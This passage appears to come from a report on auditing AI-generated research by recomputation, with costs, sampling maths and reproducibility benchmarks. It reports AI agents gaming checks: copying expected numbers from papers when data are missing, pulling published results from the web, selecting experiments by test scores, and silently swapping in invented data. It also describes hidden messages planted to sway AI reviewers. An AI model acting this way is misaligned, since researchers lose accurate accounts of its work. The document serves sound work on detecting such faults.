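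Running the same code on a related quantity with a known answer could verify more of the analysis. In *Agentic AI*, Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026) used the same 1994 data to measure thrust, which describes how closely the particles in a collision line up along one axis. Physicists directed the agents and checked each stage. They compared the number of events that survived each selection with published figures, and traced an unexpected excess in one direction to a region of the detector. After correcting the data for detector effects, they reapplied those effects to see whether they recovered the original data. They then compared the result with ALEPH's own thrust measurement from 2004.

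If the code behind the Lund measurement also reproduced the published thrust values, that would be evidence that its event selection and much of its detector correction are right. The agreement would not test the steps that only the Lund measurement uses, such as reconstructing the order in which a jet's particles split off.

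## When recomputation is feasible and what it costs

Whether an auditor can recompute a finding depends on practical matters, such as whether the necessary data and simulations are available. Moreno and colleagues could analyse collisions from 1994 because CERN had kept the data, but they couldn't directly test their largest source of uncertainty because they had no second detector simulation.

### Six conditions

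The auditor needs an established observable. Eulig's companion check took one extra calculation on existing files, but only because physicists already knew that the early-photon fraction was a sound measure. When no such observable is known, the auditor has to use the substitutes described in "Checks when the correct observable is unknown".

The saved data must also be detailed enough to compute the observable. Eulig's simulator wrote one row for each photon, with an event number and an arrival time, the two columns required to compute f_early. Suppose the agent had saved only the average arrival time of each event. An event with photons at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 10 and 13.8 nanoseconds has an average of 5 nanoseconds, and so does one with photons at 0, 3, 5, 7 and 10. But f_early(1 ns) is 0.6 for the first event and 0.2 for the second. The auditor couldn't recover that difference from the averages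 and would have to obtain the photon files or run the simulation again.

The same files also record the process that produced each photon, and this detail allows more checks. Eulig used it to show that 20 to 30 per cent of the light in muon events comes from secondary electrons, which 16 of the 20 Opus reports never mention.

Software is rarely an obstacle to recomputing f_early, which takes a few lines of Python. If an analysis depends on a specialised program that no longer runs, the auditor has to repair it, replace it or leave the claim unchecked. Poor documentation can also leave claims unchecked. In early tests, Huang's agents often skipped calculations because they wrongly concluded that Quantum ESPRESSO couldn't do them. Adding two short text files about its commands and pseudopotentials, and a rule to consult them before giving up, ended these refusals in a test on 15 papers.

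The calculation has to fit the available hardware and time. Huang's agents worked on a single workstation with about 12 processor cores, and declared claims out of scope if checking them would take longer than the two to four hours they had. Tight limits therefore leave the claims that need the most computation unchecked, and these may also be the ones whose calculations the fewest people have repeated.

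Recomputation requires results that are stable enough to compare. Eulig's runs at 25 metres recorded too few photons to meet this requirement. More events would help in that case, but in some calculations the instability comes from the equations, and more data won't remove it.

Finally, recomputation can show that two numbers differ, but someone has to judge which one to believe. Models can do part of this work. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, agents that checked one another's analyses found the substantive errors before the human reviewers did, but people still decided what it meant when a result changed with the method.

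### Where the conditions hold

Materials simulation meets most of the conditions for recomputation. Quantum ESPRESSO and some other programs are free, although VASP, one of the most widely used, requires a paid licence. The inputs are small, and many calculations finish within hours. Access to the papers is a bigger obstacle. Huang started from 30,779 papers that cite Quantum ESPRESSO, and only 10,926 had both a full text and supplementary files that could be downloaded without an institutional login. One of the 111 papers in the final study still lacked an essential input, the coordinates of its atoms, which were available only by subscription.

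Several particle physics experiments publish their collision data, but not always everything an auditor needs. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Analysis of CMS Open Data*, had OpenAI's Codex repeat a published measurement of how often proton collisions produce the J/ψ, a particle that can decay into two muons. The public archive had no suitable simulated decays, so Codex set up the experiment's old software and simulated 238,180 of them. Machine-readable calibrations were not available for most of the triggers, the rules that decide which collisions to record, so the team used a single trigger that it could simulate and lost about 92 per cent of the published sample.

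Codex could still measure 39 of the 44 published values. The ratio of its results to the published ones averaged 1.000, with a spread of 0.215, but Codex had the published table from the start. In a typical case, it got 2.23 ± 0.36 nanobarns per GeV where CMS had published 2.54 ± 0.14 (with the separate uncertainties combined). The 12 per cent difference is less than one standard deviation, so an error of that size in a single value would go unnoticed. The average is a stricter test, but the amount of collision data was uncertain by 11 per cent, and an error there would shift all 39 values together, so an average ratio of 0.92 would have been just as acceptable.

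Cui and colleagues judged each difference against the larger of the two uncertainties, because they couldn't calculate the correlation between the results. For sampling error this is close to right. If the smaller sample is part of the larger one and both analyses treat the events alike, the variance of the difference is

σ_d² = σ_small² − σ_large²

With a twelfth of the data, σ_small is about 3.5 times σ_large, so σ_d is 0.96σ_small.

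The public release included only glancing collisions between lead nuclei. CMS's main analysis compares lead collisions with proton collisions in three ranges, from head-on to glancing, and the public files don't fully cover any of them. Codex found the restriction in the processing records, and the team switched to another published measurement that covered the same range as the public data. The ratio averaged 1.158 across that measurement's six values.

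Climate models fail the stability condition. They are chaotic, so tiny differences grow until two runs have different weather. A new computer or compiler can introduce such a difference through rounding error. A simple formula shows how fast the growth can be. If a number x between 0 and 1 is repeatedly replaced with 4x(1 − x), a difference between two starting values roughly doubles at each step, so a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ makes the results unrelated after about 50 steps.

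Climate modellers use a statistical consistency test instead of requiring exact agreement. They run the original model many times with tiny changes to the starting temperatures and check whether the new run falls within the spread. If 30 runs give an average temperature of 14.20 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.05, a new result of 14.24 is consistent and one of 14.60 isn't. The test requires 30 runs instead of one, and it will usually miss a bug that shifts the temperature by 0.03 degrees.

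Studies on confidential records can meet every condition except access. The market data in the pilot study of *When AI Analysts Disagree* are only mildly restricted, since anyone with a subscription can use them. The study gave its agents read-only access inside isolated containers. In trial runs without isolation, agents found and copied each other's results, which would ruin an audit. With medical or tax records, an outside auditor may have to write a script and ask the data holder to run it and return only the totals. This works when the observable is simple, but mismatches are hard to trace because the auditor can't see the individual records.

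In laboratory biology, an auditor can recompute the statistics but often can't check the claim. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite goals. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no connection. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first agent reported a change of −0.045 points on a depression questionnaire for every 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.068 to −0.023. The second reported a change of +0.0005 points for every 1 nanomole per litre, with an interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060.

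In the same units, the second interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060 and includes the first agent's estimate, so the results conflict less than the conclusions do. Recomputing each analysis would presumably confirm both results, but neither can show whether vitamin D affects depression, because healthier people may spend more time in the sun. Fa and Culjak argue that only new measurements, such as a trial that assigns people to take vitamin D, can rule out such explanations.

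Large model-training runs are usually too expensive to repeat, but an auditor may still be able to download the trained model, or its saved answers, and recompute its test scores. This checks the scores but not claims about the training, such as that a new method halved training time. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, makes a similar distinction. Agents may use result files that the original researchers released, but a claim that relies on such a file doesn't count as reproduced. If the claim is that one method beats another, the auditor also has to check that the agent ran the weaker method properly, because neglecting the baseline can make the other method look better than it is.

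### The transistor study

Huang's most detailed audit shows that one missing condition can cause a lot of work. It concerned a 2016 paper by Giovanni Pizzi and colleagues, who simulated transistors made from single layers of arsenic or antimony atoms. The gate, which switches the current, was 5, 6 or 7 nanometres long. Pizzi's team concluded that all the devices met the semiconductor industry's target for current.

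An agent in the 111-paper study had reproduced the first stages of the calculation, then stopped because the last stage needed NanoTCAD ViDES, a program outside its instructions. The program was last updated in 2016. Huang and an agent spent about a week getting it to work.

The program was written for an obsolete version of Python, and it could return unreliable results without an error message. It also doubled the current to account for the two directions of electron spin, although the new input already included both. Several of these bugs partly cancelled each other for the transistors in the paper, so some results looked nearly right before the program was correct. Huang found the remaining bugs by simulating transistors of other shapes, where the errors no longer cancelled.

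The repaired program gave currents about 93 per cent of the published values for arsenic and 88 per cent for antimony. A fresh agent then spent 131 minutes reviewing the paper. It listed 14 concerns before using any tools. In an earlier trial, an agent that had read about the tools first listed five. Another agent took 54 minutes to check the review, run further calculations and write a six-page comment.

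The strongest objection concerns the electrical resistance where metal contacts meet the atomic layer. Pizzi and colleagues had set it to zero, and said that their currents were therefore upper limits. The agent estimated the effect with

I = I₀/(1 + gR)

where I₀ is the current with perfect contacts, R is the contact resistance and g measures how strongly the current responds to the gate voltage. The current falls to the target T when R = (I₀/T − 1)/g. For the 5-nanometre arsenic transistor, I₀/T is 1.33 and g is 10,591 siemens per metre, so R can be at most 31 ohm-micrometres. The lowest resistance that Huang cites for a contact to any such layer is 123. The last column shows what the formula gives with that record contact:

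| Gate length (nm) | Current with perfect contacts ÷ target | Highest resistance that meets the target (ohm-micrometres) | Current with the record contact ÷ target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.33 | 31 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 2.12 | 77 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 125 | 1.01 |

Huang summarises the outcome as robust at 7 nanometres, marginal at 6 and a failure at 5. The failure at 5 is convincing. "Robust" overstates the 7-nanometre result, because the device needs a record contact to clear the target by 1 per cent. The agent describes this result more cautiously in its own comment. "Marginal" at 6 nanometres depends on including a wider range of reported contacts, some as low as 50.

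An auditor could have raised this objection without repairing the program, because it uses only numbers from the original paper. The other main objection, that antimony transistors tolerate extra doping (added charge carriers) badly, required the repaired program. When the agent tripled the doping at 5 nanometres, a measure of how sluggishly the transistor switches off rose by a factor of 4.1 for antimony and 2.2 for arsenic. The finding that antimony does worse than arsenic is more believable than either factor, since the published factor for arsenic is only 1.5 and the repaired program reproduced the current least accurately for the 5-nanometre antimony device, at 66 per cent of the published value.

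The agent's other calculations either supported the paper or went wrong. A more accurate method raised the arsenic layer's band gap, a key property, by 69 per cent but changed the current by only 4 per cent. The agent also calculated how the atoms vibrate, but it misinterpreted the results. It drew a straight line through three points and took this as a sign that the layer is unstable. A reviewer of Huang's manuscript noticed from reading it that the line had the wrong shape for this kind of vibration.

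Neither main objection appears among the 21 concerns in the paper's published peer review, which the reviewing agent was not allowed to see. But this is one deliberately chosen paper, and the audit mostly confirmed its calculations while challenging the conclusion that Pizzi and colleagues drew from them.

### What audits have cost

Huang expects the week of repairs to be needed only once. If that week is 40 hours and each audit after the repairs takes about three, the first paper takes 43 hours, but the average falls to seven hours per paper if ten papers that use the same program are worth auditing.

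*ReproBridge* (2026) turns machine-learning papers into packages that agents can reproduce more cheaply. Packaging 36 papers recovers its cost only after agents have reproduced the whole set 8 to 13 times, depending on the model. That investment makes sense for papers that many groups build on, but few papers are checked that often.

Other projects report what they spent on individual audits. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) tests claimed discoveries by AI research agents against challengers and control runs. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) describes several reproductions of computing research. *When AI Analysts Disagree* and *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) go beyond recomputation because their agents also try other defensible methods.

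| Source | Work | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eulig | One observable on existing files | One extra calculation |
| *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* | 419 agent sessions on one task, 504 on another | $54.27 and $61.13 |
| *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* | All case studies | About $34 |
| *When AI Analysts Disagree* | One paper, with alternative methods | $28 to $96 (median $56), 2.0 to 4.9 agent hours |
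| *ReproBridge* | One reusable package | $139.61 |
| Huang | One materials paper | 2 to 4 hours on one workstation |
| *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* | One paper, with alternative methods | About 88 agents, 22 hours and 126 million tokens (medians) |

The dollar figures are mostly fees for using the models, and people's time can easily cost more. The FABRIC researchers estimate that AI reduced their effort by a factor of four to six, but they compared their recorded hours with their memory of similar past work. Follow-up also takes time. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, clearing five reports that a reviewing model had refused took 31 more rounds of review. Most rounds changed what the reports claimed about their measurements, and many of the later refusals concerned repairs made to satisfy an earlier round.

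Producing an analysis can be much cheaper than checking one. The system in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) generates a social-science study in 20 to 25 minutes for $0.80 to $1.50. An audit at the median price in *When AI Analysts Disagree* would cost roughly 40 to 70 times as much. Anyone generating hundreds of studies will probably have to audit only some of them, or only parts of each.

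### Partial audits

An auditor can save money by recomputing fewer steps or fewer claims. Starting from a saved intermediate file skips the expensive early steps, but any error in those steps carries over into the recomputed result. Recomputing a random selection of claims checks every step behind them but leaves the other claims unchecked.

If k of a report's N claims are faulty and the auditor draws n of them at random, the chance of drawing at least one faulty claim is

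1 − C(N − k, n)/C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. For a report with 40 claims:

| Claims recomputed | 1 faulty claim | 4 faulty claims | 10 faulty claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 43% | 78% |
| 10 | 25% | 70% | 96% |
| 20 | 50% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

A small sample will usually expose a report with many mistakes but is likely to miss a single one. The check can also miss a faulty claim that is in the sample. If it detects 80 per cent of the faulty claims it examines, the 70 per cent in the middle of the table falls to 60 per cent.

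A report with faulty claims can also produce a clean sample. If all ten recomputed claims match, the auditor can rule out ten or more faulty claims among the 40 with 95 per cent confidence, assuming that the check catches every faulty claim it tests. A report with nine faulty claims would produce a clean sample about 5 per cent of the time, and one with four would do so 30 per cent of the time.

The formula gives all claims equal weight, but they are seldom equally important. The auditor should usually recompute the main conclusion and whatever it depends on, then draw the rest of the sample at random. The agent shouldn't know which claims the auditor will draw, and shouldn't choose them.

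### Whether an audit pays

An audit is worth its cost if

p × r × L > A

where p is the chance that the finding is faulty, r is the chance that the audit catches the fault, L is the loss if nobody catches it, and A is the cost of the audit. Suppose p is 10 per cent, r is 70 per cent and the audit costs $56. It pays if a fault would cost more than 56/0.07, or $800. That is little for a drug trial or a factory design, but a lot for a chart in an internal newsletter.

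The audit cost, A, should include the time people spend investigating flagged findings. If the audit also flags 5 per cent of sound findings, it flags 11.5 per cent of all findings (7 per cent correctly and 4.5 per cent wrongly). If an expert investigates each flagged finding at a cost of $500, the average cost of an audit rises by $57.50, and the loss needed to justify the audit rises from $800 to about $1,620.

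Nobody knows p or r well for AI-generated analyses, since most measurements of r come from planted faults. The auditor can try a pessimistic and an optimistic value for each. If the audit is worthwhile in both cases, better estimates wouldn't change the decision. An audit that finishes after someone has acted on the finding may prevent very little of the loss.

### A short decision procedure

1. Write down the claim and estimate what it would cost to be wrong. If that is less than a cheap audit would justify, label the finding as unchecked and stop.
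2. Look for an established observable that measures the claim. If there isn't one, use a regime-shift check or another substitute. If the claim is about cause and effect and the data can't settle it, ask for a new experiment.
3. Open the data files and confirm that they contain what the observable needs. If they don't, ask for the less processed data.
4. Run the second calculation on one small case with a known answer. This tests the software and gives an estimate of the full cost.
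5. If the full cost is too high, recompute the main claim and a random sample of the others.
6. Before comparing any results, set the tolerance and decide who will investigate a mismatch. If nobody can, find that person before paying for the calculation.

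## Recomputation in scientific reproducibility practice

An outside auditor's ability to recompute a result depends on what the original researchers made available, which for published work is largely decided by journals. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) distinguishes three ways to test a published result on its original data: rerunning the original code (re-execution), working out the result again from the paper's description (a form of recomputation), and trying reasonable alternative methods. The journal checks described below at most rerun the code.

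### What journals check

The simplest check is whether the data and code files exist. *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals*, published by STM, a trade association of academic publishers, describes an analysis of papers in *Science*. All the papers had a statement about where to find the data, and 69 per cent shared data online or in the supplementary material. But authors did not routinely share the values behind their graphs, and many left out code. An analysis like this can't show whether the shared code runs.

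The American Economic Association (AEA) *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires authors to provide every program that prepares the data or produces a result. Ideally, these programs regenerate all the tables and figures with minimal human intervention. A data editor reviews each package before publication and sends the authors a report on what to fix. The AEA Data Editor's *impacts of aea data editing* counts 4,470 such reports on about 2,791 manuscripts, and most papers needed no more than two rounds. The check is more limited for short conference papers, according to the AEA Data Editor's *Preparing Replication Packages for 2026 AEA Papers and Proceedings* (2026).

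The AEA's check normally includes running the programs, but confidential data can prevent this. The economist Seibold used records held by the German State Pension Fund for a paper in the *American Economic Review*. Seibold had to visit the fund for a week to run the full analysis for the replication package, and found a small error in the results. The journal could only check the package manually.

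Even a complete AEA check is only re-execution, so it wouldn't find the mistake in the leap-year count.

### How often published code reruns

In 2026, *Scaling Reproducibility* reported on 384 quantitative studies published between 2010 and 2025 in three leading political science journals. The studies contained 3,382 statistical models. An AI-assisted workflow fetched each study's files, rebuilt its software environment, ran the code and compared the output with the published regression tables.

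The share of fully reproducible papers rose from 29.6 per cent to 79.8 per cent after the journals adopted transparency rules. Of the 251 papers whose replication packages the workflow could get, 237 (94.4 per cent) reproduced in full and 14 did not. Another 133 papers had no accessible package, so missing files were a much bigger problem than broken code.

Some of the rise may come from a general trend towards sharing data, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate that trend from the effect of the rules. The rates also measure only whether the code produces the published tables.

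### Agents that rerun code

*CORE-Bench* (2024) was an early test of whether AI agents can reproduce published results, with 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences. An agent has to get a paper's code running and answer questions about the output. The best agent in 2024 solved 60 per cent of the tasks at the easiest level. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top score at the hardest level, where the agent gets no instructions for running the code, rose from 19 per cent in 2024 to 51.1 per cent with Claude Opus 4.1, but progress was uneven, and GPT-5 solved only 26.7 per cent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025).

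Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reported in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that by June 2026 the benchmark could no longer separate the best agents. They read the agents' logs and found errors in 15 tasks, including wrong reference answers, and shortcuts in 20. In one kind of shortcut, a file already contained the result, so an agent could read it without running anything. On a corrected version with 39 tasks, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task and several other agents solved 38.

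Those scores depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9 per cent of the tasks with OpenAI's Codex and 51.3 per cent with the benchmark's software. In one of the failures, the agent found its data folder empty, searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted a number from a different experiment. Its answer would have matched if it had picked the right number.

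Nadgir and colleagues also compared agents that repaired the original code with agents that abandoned it and wrote their own. Repairs led to the right answer 95.2 per cent of the time and rewrites 67.8 per cent. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both. A rewrite is closer to recomputation than a repair is, so an auditor who gets a mismatch from an agent's rewrite should suspect the rewrite too. The agent's confidence is little help. In repeated runs, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and it averaged 32.1 per cent although agents were right 93 per cent of the time.

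### Social science papers with missing data

Alizadeh and colleagues built a harder test of honesty into SocSci-Repro-Bench, which has 221 tasks from 54 papers. For 211 tasks, the team had run the original code three times and got identical results. The other ten lack necessary data or code, so the right answer is that the result can't be reproduced from the files. The team removed titles and authors' names from the files.

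Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 93.4 per cent of the tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex solved 62.1 per cent. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0 per cent of the papers, compared with 35.8 per cent for Codex. Much of the gap came from code that Codex couldn't get to run, although the two agents also had slightly different prompts. Because the team kept only papers with working code, these scores measure the agents' performance and are weak evidence of how reproducible social science is.

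The team then repeated the test with the published paper among the files. In a further version, they also told the agents to try defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to the paper:

| Condition | Claude Code, all tasks | Claude Code, ten impossible tasks | Codex, all tasks | Codex, ten impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data only | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% (90% in a later passage) |
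| With the paper | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
| With the paper and the instruction to match it | 94.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

With the paper available, Claude Code gave a wrong answer in 11 of 30 attempts at the impossible tasks. Alizadeh and colleagues found that agents tended to take the expected number from the paper when they should have reported that the data were missing. They attribute the low scores in the last row to the instruction to match the paper. Codex's results fit that explanation, but Claude Code had already done slightly worse with the paper alone. With only ten such tasks, neither comparison is precise.

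The agents' overall scores rose while the agents became less trustworthy. If the paper prints all the answers, an agent that copies every number without running anything would score 211 out of 221 (95.5 per cent), higher than any score in the table.

### Recomputing 2,190 claims about cancer

In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (October 2026), Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues reported a test in which the agent had to write the analysis itself. They chose 20 papers based on SEER, an American cancer registry. Ten were the most cited papers that qualified, and ten were more recent. The agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, received each paper, the registry data and 40 manuals and reference documents.

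The team first split the papers' 901 findings into 2,190 claims, each with one target. For example, one finding gives the mean age, median age and age range of women with a rare breast cancer, and each became a separate claim. A numerical claim counted as "reproduced" if the agent's result was within 5 per cent of the published one, and as "close" if it was within 10 per cent.

The agent reproduced 1,694 claims (77.4 per cent) and came close on 76. The rate for single papers ran from 53.3 per cent, for a study of cervical cancer, to 99.5 per cent, for one of bone cancer. The tolerance made a large difference, since only 57.6 per cent of the numerical claims matched to within 1 per cent. The other 420 claims failed for these reasons:

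| Cause | Claims |
|---|---|
| The data were unavailable | 212 |
| Another data problem, such as records revised since publication | 39 |
| The agent made a mistake | 48 |
| The paper didn't fully specify the analysis | 47 |
| The agent had to approximate unavailable software | 28 |
| The team probably extracted or graded the claim wrongly | 20 |
| Unknown | 26 |

Without the 212 claims whose data were unavailable, the success rate would be 85.6 per cent. The data problems arose even though the team had picked papers to avoid them. In 2022 the registry dropped Detroit from its new releases, which makes many older studies impossible to repeat exactly. The team therefore used only papers based on a set of nine regional registries for which a version that includes Detroit still exists.

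### When a matching number earns no credit

Liu and colleagues required more than a matching number. A language model read the agent's report on each finding and judged, for every claim, whether the report gave the result, whether the method was valid for that claim, and whether the agent had computed the answer or looked it up. Ordinary code compared the numbers only if all three judgments were satisfactory.

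The breast cancer study covers women diagnosed from 1977 to 2006 and gives their mean age as 63. An agent that got 63 would receive no credit if it used the wrong years, if its report was too vague to show which years it used, or if it recalled, copied or searched for the number. It could consult the registry's manuals as long as it then did the calculation. An exact match alone did not count as evidence of copying.

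This rule deals with several of the cases described under "What a matching number can hide", but it depends on the accuracy of the agent's report, because the grading model did not see or run the code. The agent had the paper, so it could have copied the 63 and described a calculation it never ran.

An auditor can expose a number that the agent's code didn't produce by running the saved code without access to the paper or the internet. The auditor should also read the code for typed-in answers. In the logs, the auditor may find a web search or an opened results file, as Nadgir and colleagues did. The auditor can also remove the necessary data, as Zhang and Li did, and see whether the published number still appears.

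Hiding the paper's identity gives weaker evidence of retrieval. On 28 social science papers from CORE-Bench, Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex both scored 100 per cent when the files named the paper. Without the names, Claude Code scored 88.9 per cent and Codex 76.5 per cent. The researchers conclude that the original scores partly measured retrieval. But Codex also failed to complete 16.7 per cent of the tasks without the names, up from none, so the names may have helped it set up the code as well as find answers.

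Liu and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol the research questions and the data without the papers, which left the least to copy, and asked each for 20 reports. One report covered the wrong years. A model compared the other 39 with the papers and found no contradiction in their central conclusions. The agents may still have known the answers from training, since several of the papers are famous in their field and one has 1,628 citations.

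### The published number as the target

A reproduction benchmark usually treats the published number as correct, so an agent that finds a mistake in a paper loses marks. Under the 5 per cent rule, Huang's agent would have failed on tungsten disulfide, even though measurements support its result over the paper's. Huang's iron calculation would have passed because its errors cancelled.

The table of failures in the cancer study has no row for mistakes in the papers. A failure caused by a wrong published number would have to be listed under another cause, such as "unknown". The study therefore doesn't show how many of the 420 failures came from such mistakes.

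*REPRO-Bench* (2025) comes closer to an audit. It uses 112 social science papers that already have reproduction reports, and agents must judge whether each paper is consistent with its data and code, which is harder than matching a number. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the best agent in 2025 was right 36.6 per cent of the time. Consistency does not show that a result is correct, however, because a paper and its code can both be wrong.

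The part of the cancer study that looked for weaknesses in the papers started with 579 findings for which every claim had been reproduced. Agents changed one choice at a time, such as which tumours to include, and reran the analysis. For 55 findings (9.5 per cent), at least one of six agent set-ups reported a major effect, but two or more agreed on only 14 of them.

A co-author with medical expertise examined ten of these cases and found that nine did not hold up. In one, the agent had added 3,974 bone cancer records that the original researchers had good reason to leave out. In the tenth, the paper attributed a rise in head and neck melanomas mainly to the nasal cavity, but the agent compared the nasal trend directly with the trend elsewhere and found no significant difference (p = 0.46). The data are noisy, so this doesn't prove that the trends are equal, and a statistician still needs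 to review the case. If the agent is right, the paper's numbers are correct but its conclusion is too strong, an error that recomputing the numbers would not reveal.

### Finding faults with logs and code

Some faults leave every reported number reproducible. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. Both choose among competing experiments partly by their scores on the test data, which researchers are supposed to save for a final check. When the team reversed the test scores, so that the experiment that did worst on the other data had the best test score, The AI Scientist v2 picked that experiment 49 per cent of the time, up from zero. An auditor who recomputed the winning score would confirm it and miss the fault, which lies in how the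 system chose the winner.

The systems also replaced the data. In one experiment, the team secretly made 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels wrong, so no sound method should have scored much above 80 or 70 per cent. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 per cent in three of 20 runs. It had used a subset of the data or invented its own, rather than looking at the test answers, and the finished papers did not always mention the change of data.

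Luo and colleagues then measured how much the records help a reviewer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 200 projects for each of four faults, half of them faulty, first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well:

| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing benchmarks that flatter the method | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
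| Reporting a misleading measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Choosing results by their test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the paper alone was almost useless. The largest gains are for the two faults that the team planted by hand because the systems rarely or never produced them. For the fault of using test data in training, the team edited the logs to match the altered code, but a real system might not leave such clear evidence.

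Even with access to the logs and code, the model wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 submissions were faulty, it would flag about 78 of them, along with 270 sound ones. This is too many false alarms for automatic rejection, but the flags could help an editor decide which papers to examine first. A newer model might make fewer errors.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every AI-generated manuscript. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide further support in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*. They checked whether claims by AI research systems matched their sources, code and experiments. Across 344 checks on three existing systems, they confirmed 14 mismatches and could not decide 172 cases, mostly for lack of records. For their own system, which links each claim to its evidence,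 they confirmed 3 mismatches in 362 checks and left 26 undecided. They point out that a missing record makes a claim unverifiable but not necessarily false.

### Objections to mandatory deposits

Depositing everything takes time. The *American Economic Review* conditionally accepted Seibold's paper in June 2020 and gave final acceptance in December, after work on the replication package and a round of revisions. An agent's code and logs already exist as files, so saving them should take much less effort than reconstructing a human project. Agents can also make checking faster. In a randomised trial by Nadgir and colleagues, five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, and took 2.11 times as long without an agent as with one. All five also co-wrote the study, and the trial did not measure whether their results were correct.

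Confidentiality is harder to answer. The AEA requires authors to share their programs even when they can't share the raw data, so a reader can at least look for bugs. Recomputation still needs someone with access to the data, as with Seibold's week at the pension fund. Logs are also difficult to share because an agent often prints records while it works. Somebody would have to remove private details before depositing the logs, and might also remove evidence of a fault.

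People could also try to deceive an AI auditor. Luo and colleagues cite reports of researchers hiding messages in papers to get favorable reviews from AI reviewers, and long logs offer more places to hide them. They also warn that their method may miss faults that the logs don't record. Omissions would be harder if the computing platform, rather than the agent, kept the logs. Recomputing the result from the data avoids the hidden messages, provided the auditor's agent doesn't read the paper or logs first.

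### What to deposit

The failures in these studies suggest what an AI-generated analysis should leave behind:

| Deposit | Reason |
|---|---|
| Every program, from the raw data to the final results | The AEA already requires this, even for data that authors can't share. |
| The exact version of the data, including the values behind graphs | Data problems caused 251 of the 420 failures that Liu and colleagues classified. STM found that authors often omit the values behind graphs. |
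| The population, variable definitions, denominators and model settings | In the study by Liu and colleagues, 47 claims failed because the paper didn't fully specify the analysis. |
| The software packages with their versions, and file paths that work on other computers | Missing packages, fixed paths and version conflicts stopped Codex in the tests by Alizadeh and colleagues. |
| Results before rounding | The grading method of Liu and colleagues uses them where they exist. |
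| The complete log, including experiments that the report leaves out | Luo and colleagues need the unreported results to detect selective reporting. |
| A link from each claim to the code version, settings and experiment behind it | Wang and colleagues found that many claims are impossible to check without one. |

The depositor can test the package before anyone else uses it. *CORE-Bench* proposed in 2024 that authors use agents to verify their own work before publication. For an AI-generated analysis, that means giving a new agent the data and definitions, but not the report, code or logs, and asking it to compute the main result. If the agent has to guess at a definition or can't find a file, a later auditor will have the same problem.
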